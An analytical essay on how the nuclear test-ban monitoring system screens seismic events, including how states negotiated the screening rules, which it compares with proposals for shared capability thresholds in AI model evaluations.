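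Two explosions are far too few to measure how often a rule removes explosions by mistake, so the team also applied the criteria to 45 past explosions at the Nevada Test Site and 48 at Semipalatinsk, bringing the total to 95. If a rule wrongly removed 2.5 per cent of explosions, it would make two or three mistakes on average in a sample of this size, and none would not be surprising. Even if a rule made no mistakes in the sample, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent.

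The sites also made the test easier, because released strain had often weakened the surface waves at Semipalatinsk. Almost all the explosions were at Semipalatinsk or in Nevada, so the test could provide little evidence about a new site with different rock.

The sample of natural events was large enough to be informative. If depth and Ms:mb removed fewer than half of them, as in Fisk and colleagues' regional study, those two criteria alone would have left more than 15,000 on the list. The present rules, with the moved Ms:mb line and no regional score, should leave a larger share of events on the list given the same measurements.

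### Explosions and earthquakes that resemble each other

In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) list several cases from the literature in which experts misidentified events. In one, researchers identified a Chinese explosion as an earthquake. In another, researchers mistook waves from a local earthquake for those of a Pakistani explosion. No screening threshold would have prevented the second mistake, because the measurements came from the wrong event.

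Some underground explosions at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, produced inverted surface waves, with the ground rising where it should have fallen. The usual explanation is that strain released from the rock produced a wave of opposite sign that was stronger than the explosion's own. Ms depends only on the height of the wave, so it does not show the reversal. If the released strain were strong enough, the reversed wave could be larger than the wave from the explosion alone, which would move the event towards the earthquake side of the line.

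The earthquakes most likely to look like explosions are shallow ones in which one block of rock is pushed up over another. Ogden and colleagues note that these earthquakes can have a small Ms for their mb and simple P-waves. Their first motion at distant stations is often upwards, as it is for an explosion. An earthquake near Lop Nor on 13 March 2003 was hard to identify as one using the existing criteria. The depth rule can't screen out such earthquakes unless they are well below 10 km.

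### Three events at mines

Alvizuri and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, compared the program's results for three events at mines. All three were of moderate size, and the program put each in a different category:

| Event | mb | Ms | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiruna iron mine, Sweden, 18 May 2020 | 4.7 | 3.9 | −2.03 | Not screened out |
| Crab Orchard limestone mine, Tennessee, 13 August 2021 | 4.0 | None | None | Insufficient data |
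| Apatite mine, Kola Peninsula, Russia, 5 March 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.23 | Screened out |

The slides also give Kiruna's Ms as 3.0. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the abstract of the same talk, *Seismic Source Characterization and Screening with Moment Tensors* (Alvizuri, Kohler and colleagues, 2023), gives 3.9 with the same score. Either value would have kept the event on the list.

There was little doubt about the cause of the Kiruna event, which the mining company and several seismological agencies attributed to mining. It closed many parts of the mine, and 253 local sensors recorded about 80,000 aftershocks. The screening score doesn't include any of this evidence. The difference between mb and Ms was 0.8, which is on the explosion side of the line at 0.64. The program would have removed the event only if its surface waves had been about twice as high.

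The old line would probably have screened out the Kiruna mine event. At mb 4.7, the line was at Ms 3.68, and Kiruna was 0.22 above it, with a margin of error of perhaps 0.16. Keeping this event was one drawback of the change that followed North Korea's second test. The difference between mb and Ms was 0.9 for the test and 0.8 for the mine event, so a line that reliably separated them would have to fit into a gap about as wide as the measurement error.

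In Tennessee the difficulty was a lack of data. Only two stations supplied an mb, and none measured surface waves.

The Kola event had much stronger surface waves for its size, and the program removed it. With an Ms of 3.5 instead of 3.6, it would probably have stayed. The slides describe the mine as an open pit, with a question mark. If the event was a blast in the pit, the Ms:mb rule removed an explosion. Removing it would have been right under the treaty because the explosion would have been chemical, but the rule can't distinguish chemical explosions from nuclear ones. This matters here because the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes near the same spot in 1972 and 1984.

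Alvizuri and colleagues reasonably call the screening inconsistent. But they overstate the result when they write that the program screened the Kiruna collapse "as explosive", because the program has no category for explosions.

### What a moment tensor adds

To find out what happened at the three mines, the team worked out how the rock had moved. A moment tensor describes this as a set of forces at the source. It is a table of three rows and three columns, but because the table is symmetrical, only six of its nine numbers are independent:

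M = [ Mxx Mxy Mxz ; Mxy Myy Myz ; Mxz Myz Mzz ]

Aligning the axes with the source reduces the table to three numbers, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, for the push or pull along three perpendicular directions. An explosion pushes outwards equally along all three, which gives (1, 1, 1). Slip on a fault pushes out along one direction and pulls in along another, which gives (1, 0, −1). A flat cavity whose roof falls onto its floor pulls inwards, most strongly in the vertical, which gives (−1, −1, −3) for typical rock.

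A single angle can then express how much of the source was a change in volume:

sin δ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (√3 × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²))

The angle is +90° for a pure explosion, 0° for slip on a fault and about −60° for the closing cavity. Ms:mb has no such sign, so it cannot distinguish outward from inward motion.

To estimate the tensor, the team's program tries 40 million possible sources. For each one, it calculates the record that each station should have made and compares it with the real one. The best fits had angles of −50° for Kiruna and −70° for both Tennessee and Kola, so all three look like collapses. The same method gave angles between +53° and +66° for North Korea's nuclear tests. The Kola result is evidence against a blast in an open pit, but a collapse would be odd in an open pit, so the event may have come from underground workings nearby.

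The Kiruna result used 116 stations, most in open national networks outside the IMS. With only the 27 IMS sensors at four sites in Norway, Sweden and Finland, the best angle was −36°. That still points to a collapse, but less clearly, and the team's measure of confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.72 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The team concluded that screening needs open stations as well as the IMS. The treaty already lets a state supply data from such stations for expert analysis of a single event. Using these data in standard screening would be a larger step, because every state would have to trust stations that the treaty doesn't govern.

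A nuclear explosion can also directly cause a collapse, as North Korea's 2017 test did at the test site eight minutes later. A criterion that removed every collapse would remove that event.

### How reliable are the newer methods?

Ogden and colleagues, at Britain's AWE Blacknest, used that collapse to show how much a result can depend on the analyst's choices. Models of the Earth are imperfect, so analysts shift each calculated record by a few seconds until it lines up with the real one. They also filter the records to keep only certain frequencies. With the settings that fitted best, the source was 54 per cent inward motion. With the time shifts that had worked for the nuclear test, the source looked mostly like slip on a fault, although the fit was poor. With a different filter, it looked like an explosion, and the fit was reasonable enough that an analyst who did not already know the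 answer might have accepted it.

Part of the difficulty is that, for a source in the top 5 km, two of the tensor's six components, Mxz and Myz, produce almost no surface waves, so the records can't determine them. The records also can't separate the strength of the vertical force from that of the horizontal ones. A source that changes shape vertically without changing volume can produce the same record of vertical ground motion as an explosion. Ogden and colleagues suggest adding P-waves, which could help distinguish the two.

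The Norwegian results for the 3 km-deep (approximately) 2017 earthquake at Pohang, South Korea, call for similar caution. The best fit had an angle of −3°, as expected for slip on a fault, but the team's estimate of the most probable source type overall was −45°, near the values for the mine collapses.

With suitable settings, the Blacknest team separated the six North Korean tests, the collapse and five earthquakes into distinct groups. Outward motion made up at least half of the source in every explosion, and the earthquakes were mostly slip. The earthquakes were only between mb 3.4 and 3.8, so the method can work on events that often have no Ms. But 12 events around one test site, with the answers known in advance, are not enough to estimate an error rate. The team concludes only that the method "might" work for this site.

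A larger test used more than 1,000 moment tensors from the western United States. At the best setting, the method confused earthquakes with collapses in about 3 per cent of cases. This confusion is harmless for screening, since neither is a nuclear test. Mistaking an explosion for an earthquake or a collapse at a site where nobody has tested before would matter more. The rate of that error is as hard to measure for a new method as it was for the old ones, because there are so few explosions to test on.

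Guilhem Trilla and Cano argue in *Using Moment Tensor Inversions for Rapid Seismic Source Detection and Characterization* that screening based on arrival times and wave heights can misinterpret a source, particularly a man-made one. They calculated moment tensors for the North Korean tests, aiming to make the calculation fast enough for routine monitoring, where a method has to handle about 95 events a day.

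Alvizuri and colleagues named machine learning as a later step but did not test it. A program that learns from examples could combine measurements in ways that no fixed line can, but it needs examples of both earthquakes and nuclear explosions, and there are few explosions to learn from. A program trained on the 409 explosions in Selby's study might learn to recognise Nevada or Kazakhstan rather than explosions, and high accuracy on past events would not reveal this mistake. States would also find a learned score harder to check than one they can recalculate from two magnitudes.

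### Could a tester disguise an explosion?

To get an explosion removed from the SSEB, a tester would have to make it look deep or give it unusually strong surface waves. The depth-phase tests make it difficult to fake depth, as intended. A high surface-wave measurement depends largely on the strain already in the rock and on which stations get a usable reading. The 2009 test shows that these conditions can occur together, but North Korea could hardly have planned it. A tester who succeeded would also gain little, because the event would still be in the REB.

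The more plausible strategy is to make an explosion look small, as the United States alleges China did in 2020. Muffling weakens both kinds of wave, so it should not move an event far towards the earthquake side of the line. It pushes the event below the size at which the screening program tests events, or below the size at which enough stations record it for the REB. A test hidden at a mine where large blasts are common might well stay in the SSEB, and the deception would succeed only if the people reading the list assumed it was another mine blast.

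In each of these cases, the screening rules could work as designed and the test could still go unnoticed. Stricter thresholds would not help much. Stations closer to the site, radioactive debris and, once the treaty is in force, inspections offer a better chance of detecting such a test.

### What the mb 3.5 floor leaves untested

The floor of mb 3.5 corresponds to about 54 tonnes of TNT under the relation between mb and yield that Murphy and colleagues used. This estimate extrapolates well below the yields of most of the explosions used to derive the relation. An explosion of the same magnitude in softer or hotter rock could have a yield several times larger, and muffling would raise the yield further.

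Many events just above the floor also cannot be screened, because they lack the necessary measurements. By the same relation, Floyd's 500-tonne level for identifying events consistent with a nuclear explosion corresponds to about mb 4.2.

Lowering the floor would therefore achieve little with the present criteria. Some small deep earthquakes would drop off the list, but most small events have no Ms and an uncertain depth, so they would move from "not considered" to "insufficient data". The regional score, which Working Group B excluded, would apply to more of them.

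## Why have states disagreed about letting the secretariat screen?

Sorting events saves states work, but whoever sorts them also influences which events governments notice. During the treaty negotiations of 1994 to 1996, the United States wanted the data centre to locate and measure events and leave the sorting to each state. Most other states wanted more help, because few of them had the experts and computers to sort events themselves. The negotiators settled on an automatic filter with common criteria, with expert analysis of an event only when a state asks for it.

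Much of the public record of this argument comes from Rebecca Johnson, who followed the talks in Geneva for ACRONYM, a project of four British non-governmental organisations, and later wrote a history of them, *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009). She had coordinated Greenpeace International's work on a test ban, and on this question she clearly sides with the states that lacked experts. She refers to a more detailed history that four participants wrote in 2003, which was not yet public when her book came out. In her passages on the data centre, she attributes positions only to the United States, Germany, Australia and the non-aligned states as a bloc, and gives none for Russia, China, Britain or France.

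### The American plan for the data centre

States negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva, where the United States had an advantage because no other country had run a prototype of the data centre. In January 1995 the prototype, in Arlington, Virginia, began full-scale processing of seismic data for a worldwide trial. Bratt's *US Concept for a CTBT International Data Center* reports that by that August it was receiving 2.5 gigabytes of data a day and had 49 staff, ten of them from other countries, and that its bulletin listed about 60 events a day. Bratt worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon research arm that was building the prototype, so his paper presents the American position at first hand.

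In this plan, the centre's software and analysts would find events, locate them and calculate measurements that help to identify them, such as spectral ratios and signal complexity. But the centre would "stop short of providing a final identification". Each state would set its own criteria, and the centre's computers would automatically forward the events that met them. A government could ask, for example, for every shallow event within 500 km of its border.

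The United States accepted filtering, even by the centre's own computers, but its plan included no common standard for deciding which events looked harmless. According to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), the plan's main aim was to free the centre from the risks and responsibilities of "judging" an event. The plan would also have added little work for the United States, which was already moving the prototype's software to its own national data centre, run by the Air Force, and could sort events there. A state without such a centre would have had to build one or do without.

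### What other states asked for

A few states, which ACRONYM does not name, wanted to hear from the centre only about suspect events. Johnson writes that some non-aligned states would even have liked it to say explicitly when a state had violated the treaty. Neither idea gained much support, because most delegations thought judging compliance was partly political and belonged to states. They disagreed about how much technical help the centre should give before states made that judgement.

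The Group of 21 (G-21), the conference's non-aligned bloc, included India, Pakistan, Egypt and Mexico. On 30 June 1995 it said in a statement that the future organisation should have "the capacity and the responsibility of analysing all data". It wanted readable bulletins that highlighted unusual events and gave preliminary identifications with probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that an event was an earthquake. The group argued that this would help states make their own judgements, and rejected the American view that it would usurp them.

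The G-21 wanted two different things. One was to highlight unusual events, which would draw attention to possible tests. Johnson also describes the group as asking for at least a preliminary identification of clearly natural events, which would set those events aside and leave the rest unlabelled. Only this second request resembles what the centre does today. The June 1995 statement raised the group's concerns but did not propose a procedure, so it did not settle the matter.

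Some Western states were sympathetic. In March 1995 Australia submitted a working paper whose title proposed "automated preliminary event identification" in the centre's bulletins. Johnson cites it as an example of the concern that a system built around American capabilities would exclude most states from decisions. But she also says that Germany, a year later, was the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly on this issue. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though perhaps Australia did not present its proposal as criticism.

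In October 1995, ACRONYM thought opinions were converging. The G-21 wanted the organisation as a whole to analyse the data, and the United States wanted to keep the data centre from judging events, so the two positions did not necessarily conflict. But six months later, ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) described the question as "far from resolved".

### Alewine's three options

Ralph Alewine, a member of the American delegation, coordinated the talks on the data centre. At the end of February 1996 he set out three options. Under all three, the centre would archive the data, detect and locate events, publish lists of them and supply raw data on request. The options differed in the sorting of events and in who would pay for it.

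| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common filter | None | Automatic, with agreed criteria | The same, followed by evaluation by the centre's experts |
| Filter with a state's own criteria | By the state, or by the centre on its behalf | By the centre on request | By the centre on request |
| Standard data package per day | 50–100 megabytes | 50–100 megabytes | 5–10 megabytes |
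| Customised data for one state | Extra charge | Free within "reasonable efforts" | Free |

Johnson's book describes option 1 as sending out "just the raw data", but her April 1996 report specifies that even this option included event lists and bulletins, as Bratt's plan did.

The size of the daily package mattered in 1996. A 28.8-kilobit modem, common at the time, would have taken about four to eight hours to download 50 to 100 megabytes, less than an hour to download the package in option 3, and more than a week to download a full day of the prototype's incoming data.

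Alewine presented option 1 as the cheapest for the organisation. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any state that wanted to participate fully in decisions, because each would need its own equipment and analysts. States share the organisation's costs according to the United Nations scale, under which rich countries contribute most, but each state pays for its own national centre. Moving work from the centre to the states would therefore have shifted costs from richer countries to poorer ones. Johnson thinks participation and money were the real issues behind the technical language, and she criticises Alewine for giving too little attention to the states with fewest resources.

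Germany answered in a working paper on 12 March 1996 that it would be absurd for every state to duplicate work the centre had the staff and tools to do. It also rejected the American claim that option 3 would take over the states' judgement. In its view, all the options were technical filtering and differed only in degree; under option 3, experts would just continue filtering the events that the automatic criteria had not removed. Germany wanted something closer to option 3 than to option 2.

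The argument about duplication is convincing, but the claim about degree is weaker. Alewine described the experts' task in option 3 as helping to identify the events left in the screened bulletin. A fixed rule gives the same result for every country, and any state with the measurements can check it. An expert's opinion that an event under a particular country was probably an explosion would be much harder to check, and the country would surely treat it as an accusation.

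### How screening became the compromise

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, built on the second option. Under his proposal, the centre would screen events with common criteria, filter them with any state's own criteria, and give states some extra technical help. Delegates called this "enhanced option 2". The United States and others accepted it that May.

Johnson says that Germany's intervention made Ramaker's proposal possible, but she does not explain why the United States gave way. It probably lost little, since the centre would still not identify events, the United States could still use its own criteria, and states would still make the final judgement. It also cared more about other disputes. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists the centre's level of analysis among the five main disputes over verification, but the American delegation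 used the phrase "treaty breaker" for two others, the use of national intelligence and the rules for inspections. ACRONYM had predicted in April 1996 that the data centre would not become a treaty breaker.

The final treaty allows states to use national intelligence obtained in line with international law, which also limited how much a screened bulletin could matter. In June 1995 the G-21 had argued that decisions about inspections should rest on IMS data. Under that rule, a state seeking an inspection might have had no evidence beyond IMS data to counter a "screened out" result. China and Pakistan opposed the use of national intelligence because only a few states have advanced means of collecting it, and those states could use it selectively.

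The non-aligned states got a common filter, but not probabilities or a list of suspicious events. The organisation pays for each state's selection of standard products. Expert analysis remained, but only as a service that a state must request.

Delegations had a similar argument about what inspectors should report after visiting a site. Inspectors could provide only data, data with a technical statement, or data with both a technical statement and a technical conclusion. The statement could say that the data were characteristic of a nuclear explosion, pointed to something else or were inconclusive. ACRONYM reported in 1996 that most states preferred data with a technical statement. They were therefore willing to let inspectors say more than the data centre does in its screening, perhaps because inspectors would have examined the site itself and would be there only after a state had raised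 a suspicion.

### Does a common filter take judgement away from states?

A government with its own seismologists can recalculate a score and reject it, but one without them can do little except accept the category. The American warning about usurped judgement therefore applies most to the states that screening was supposed to help. Without screening, though, these states would have to rely on another government's analysis, probably that of a more powerful state. A published rule that their delegations had a chance to oppose seems better, at least for events the rule can test.

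The rule has not reduced states' freedom to use other information they have. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on scientific questions, stress that the states parties, not the treaty organisation, decide on compliance. The United States can therefore combine IMS data with any other objective information it has. This is much the same arrangement Bratt described in 1995, with common screening added.

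The filter also probably doesn't give officials much power. A program applies the criteria, so the secretariat has no discretion at that stage. Its analysts use their judgement earlier, before the program has calculated any score. Their decisions can change an event's category, for example when they decide whether a faint signal is an echo from the surface, or when they fix an event's depth at zero, which prevents the depth criterion from applying.

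States with large seismological laboratories have probably gained more influence than the secretariat's officials. The United States offered its prototype to the new organisation, and American contractors tested the first criteria on the prototype's data. The present Ms:mb line came from Britain's Blacknest group. Peter Marshall, one of the three scientists who proposed it, had coordinated the technical negotiations in Geneva on the monitoring network. Johnson praises him for explaining the political consequences of each technical choice, so that delegations with few experts could decide with more confidence. All states can now receive the same bulletins, but few could have worked out a better line themselves.

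The most serious objection is that the secretariat might screen out a real nuclear test. Under the American plan, a badly chosen criterion would have misled only the state that chose it, whereas a mistake in a common criterion affects everyone who relies on the screened bulletin. The common criterion nearly screened out North Korea's 2009 test. But a common criterion also gets more scrutiny. Seismologists in several countries examined the problem, and Working Group B corrected the screening line for everyone. If each state had set its own threshold, many might never have noticed that theirs was wrong.

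Human review, as proposed in option 3, would have avoided some of these errors. An expert would hardly have removed an event at North Korea's known test site, whatever its surface waves looked like, and would not have left the Kiruna mine collapse unexplained when the mining company had already reported it. But the centre's staff would then have had to examine about 60 events a day after automatic screening, and take responsibility for opinions that governments might dispute.

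### How much help has it been?

The other argument for screening was that it would reduce the work. It has done so only modestly, because the REB has grown. After screening, a little over 60 events a day now remain in the SSEB, about as many as the prototype's unscreened bulletin listed in 1995, so a small national centre that found 60 a day too many then would still find the SSEB too long.

The SSEB's 15 subscriptions suggest that the states expected to benefit have not shown much interest. The G-21 may still have been right about what its members needed. They had asked for identifications and probabilities, but the compromise gave them a list of events with the most obviously harmless ones removed. For most of the remaining events, the SSEB gives a state without experts no indication of the cause.

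National screening and expert analysis could help such a state more, but the state must know what to ask for. A government concerned about one test site could do this with some advice from the centre, but it would still need someone who could interpret the answer.

### The argument moves to Vienna

States accepted screening in May 1996 without tested criteria. The scientists running the worldwide seismic trial had said in August 1995 that they needed to do more work on measurements for characterising events and on "user-friendly products". The prototype's main test of the criteria used events from 1996 and 1997, so most of the results came after the treaty was finished.

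Working Group B was responsible for working out the details. According to a CTBTO Preparatory Commission document, it met in Vienna from 7 to 18 April 1997 under Ola Dahlman, a Swedish scientist. Dahlman had chaired the expert group behind the seismic trial. That group had studied the international exchange of seismic data since 1976. Experts from Australia, Germany, Egypt, Indonesia and Iran took part in the Vienna meeting, so states that had wanted more analysis from the centre had a say in the criteria.

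From then on, the recorded decisions concern particular rules. After the experts' meetings of 1998 and 1999, Working Group B approved a stricter Ms:mb line and decided not to use the regional score. Both decisions kept more events on the list.

The need for consensus helps explain this caution, because a state that fears a hidden test by a neighbour can hold up any criterion that might screen one out. States that fear false accusations have less reason to insist on removing more events, because listing an event as "not screened out" is not an accusation. The published accounts of these decisions give the outcomes and the technical reasons but do not say which states argued for them, so it is unclear whether the division between the United States and the G-21 continued in Vienna.

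The criteria remain provisional until the treaty is in force and the Conference of the States Parties can approve them. This may have made agreement easier, because a delegation with doubts can let the centre try out a threshold and still oppose it later at the Conference. The disadvantage is that states have never had to decide whether they would accept these criteria in a real dispute over compliance.

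### The accusation against China

The United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The accusation revived the old questions, but the event was too small for screening to help answer them. If analysts had entered it in the REB, its category would have been "not considered".

Negotiators had known that the network would have trouble with very small explosions. In 1994 experts compared designs for explosions of different sizes and estimated that a network designed for 100 tonnes of TNT would need at least 150 primary seismic stations, three times the number in the treaty. States based the design on one kiloton. Some delegations worried that the nuclear powers would treat this as permission to test below that size. Marshall replied that the figure was a practical measure for designing an affordable network and should not be confused with a threshold. The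 scientists also expected the network to detect much smaller explosions in practice.

Russia had also worried about small tests. In January 1996, after the other nuclear powers had begun to accept a ban with no minimum size, it asked for extra monitoring stations near the main test sites. It wanted to be confident that no nuclear power could secretly test below a kiloton there. China objected that its site at Lop Nor was already more closely monitored than the global average. The United States negotiated a settlement that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. China did not have to agree explicitly to the second move.

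In 1995 the United States was concerned that the centre's output might replace the judgement of states. The public exchange in 2026 partly bore this out, since China cited Robert Floyd's first statement against the accusation. But Floyd's statement was a press statement by the head of the secretariat, not the result of an agreed criterion. A "not considered" category would have been less useful to China, because it would have shown only that the event was too small to test against the criteria.

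The exchange also supported the G-21's point about unequal expertise. The United States had its own analysis, and Norway's NORSAR could examine the signals independently. A government without seismologists had no screening score and could only compare what the others said.

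## Could states agree similar screening thresholds for AI evaluation scores?

States could plausibly agree on a threshold score for deciding which AI models need a closer look. A threshold for declaring a model safe would be harder to defend, because results depend heavily on how testers run the test and nobody has a set of known dangerous models against which to check the threshold. No states appear to have agreed on either threshold, and the limits in use today come mostly from the companies that build the models.

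An AI evaluation gives a model tasks and measures how many it can do. The evaluations relevant here use tasks that resemble parts of a cyberattack or steps towards a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires action, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

### Company limits and legal limits

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for several kinds of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in the ability to improve AI.

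The levels are defined in words. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Neither condition contains a number, so two groups of experts could disagree about a model's level after seeing the same test results.

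Anthropic, a rival American developer, has its own levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers serious help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel and potentially far more destructive ones. A company can also change its levels without asking anyone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a new model came close to the Critical cyber level.

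The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a threshold agreed between states. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The developer can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, and may consider evaluation results when it does so, but the Act sets no threshold score.

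National institutes do much of the testing for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and neither sets a legal limit on scores.

### What governments have discussed

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work towards identifying thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. One example they gave was AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign the statement, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any thresholds.

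The United States and China have since begun to talk directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two would meet by November. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

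Testing came up in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That could eventually lead to common tests, which states would need before a common threshold could be meaningful. But Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

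The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would need its own threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. He suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into websites in either country. This threshold would apply after an incident, whereas an evaluation measures, before any incident, what a model could do.

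The politics are unfavourable to any binding agreement. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After Trump met President Xi in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A numerical threshold would need far more detail than a spoken understanding of this kind.

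### Proposals for a common limit

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines several nuclear agreements, including the CTBT, whose monitoring network Baker says has had no known major failures. He gives an example, without endorsing it, of a rule states might want: developers would stop training a model once its offensive cyber ability reached a certain level on "some objective benchmark". This would be a score threshold, although he proposes no figure. He focuses mainly on how states could check compliance, especially through mechanisms built into the specialised chips used for training.

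Other proposals on verification also start from computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls limits on the amount of computation relatively straightforward, and puts the largest models of that year at about 10²⁵ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale development and deployment, and builds on a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Computing power is a practical starting point because an inspector can count chips and hours without running the model, which someone would have to do to check a score.

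Computing power is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Baker therefore wanted any limit based on computing power to be updated as methods improve.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure closer to what a model has learned. A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

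log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower values are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave figures for several models. The third column shows these figures as a typical probability for the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
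|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* repeated the idea a few days later and conceded that interpreting such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Neither document gives a number for the limit, and both concern agreement between developers, not states.

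The proposal has attracted some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a member of the testing organisation METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing development but prefers it to computing power alone.

One problem with basing a treaty on this measure, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that developers use different test data, so their figures are not comparable. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, so no other company or government can repeat the calculation. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token. The step from 0.76 to the next range is only 0.06 to 0.08, and differences in data or tokens could easily change a figure by more than that. Seismologists have the same problem with mb, which differs between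 agencies.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect some of the largest gains in capability, such as those from training a model to reason step by step. If states had set a limit on perplexity in 2023, models could have become far more capable afterwards without moving any closer to it.

### How the parts of screening would carry over

Most of the machinery in Vienna has an equivalent in a model test:

| Event screening | Model test |
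|---|---|
| Agreed measurements from the IMS | The same tasks, tools, attempts and scoring rules for every model |
| Margin of error | An allowance for the number of tasks and for differences in how testers run them |
| Screening score | Distance below the limit, divided by the margin, minus 1 |
| Not considered (below mb 3.5) | Models below an agreed amount of training computation |
| Insufficient data | Too few valid results to calculate a score |
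| Screened out | Confidently below the limit on the agreed test |
| Not screened out | Tested, but not confidently below the limit |
| Final judgement by states | Governments decide whether to restrict a model or ask for more tests |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This resembles the "not screened out" category. OpenAI was still testing, but the results so far were too strong for it to place Astra confidently below the Critical level. "Insufficient data" would have meant that the tests had not shown much either way.

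The consequences differed from those in test-ban monitoring, where an event can stay in the SSEB without anyone having to act. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agents for risky actions. The difference makes sense because a company can restrict its own model while it investigates, whereas an explosion has already happened.

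On 1 September OpenAI went further, concluding in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The IDC never makes a positive identification of this kind. OpenAI had also written the definition, chosen the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do about them. Under the CTBT, no country has that much control over the assessment of an event on its own territory.

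The two announcements were only 25 days apart. A body that met as rarely as Working Group B might not have met between the first doubt and the decision.

The usual reason for screening is also weaker for AI models. The IDC needs an automatic filter because it lists so many events. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they release perhaps a few dozen a year, so experts could examine each one. A common score would be more useful for the many smaller and modified models that nobody has time to study, or to restrain companies that would otherwise interpret their own results.

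### An invented example

Suppose that states have agreed on a set of dangerous tasks and a limit of 20 per cent. A model stays off the list for closer examination only if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval around its result is below the limit. The figures are invented, but the rule follows the design of the depth and Ms:mb criteria. With p as the share of tasks solved and n as the number of tasks, the usual approximation is

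upper bound = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

score = (0.20 − p) / (1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)) − 1

One model solves 10 per cent of the tasks in two versions of the test:

| Tasks | Solved | Upper bound | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16% | +0.70 | Screened out |
| 30 | 3 | 21% | −0.07 | Not screened out |

The model is equally capable in both cases, but the shorter test provides too little evidence to clear it. This usefully gives developers a reason to run longer tests.

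Even in this simple case, states would have to settle several details, such as how to calculate the upper bound. The approximation fails when a model solves no tasks, because the margin becomes zero. A developer could run five tasks, report no successes and get an upper bound of 0 per cent. An exact calculation gives 52 per cent for the same result, and the bound drops below 20 per cent only if the model fails at least 17 tasks in a row.

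The number of attempts matters even more. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. An attacker could often keep trying, so a rule based on a single attempt might clear a model that was well above the limit in practice.

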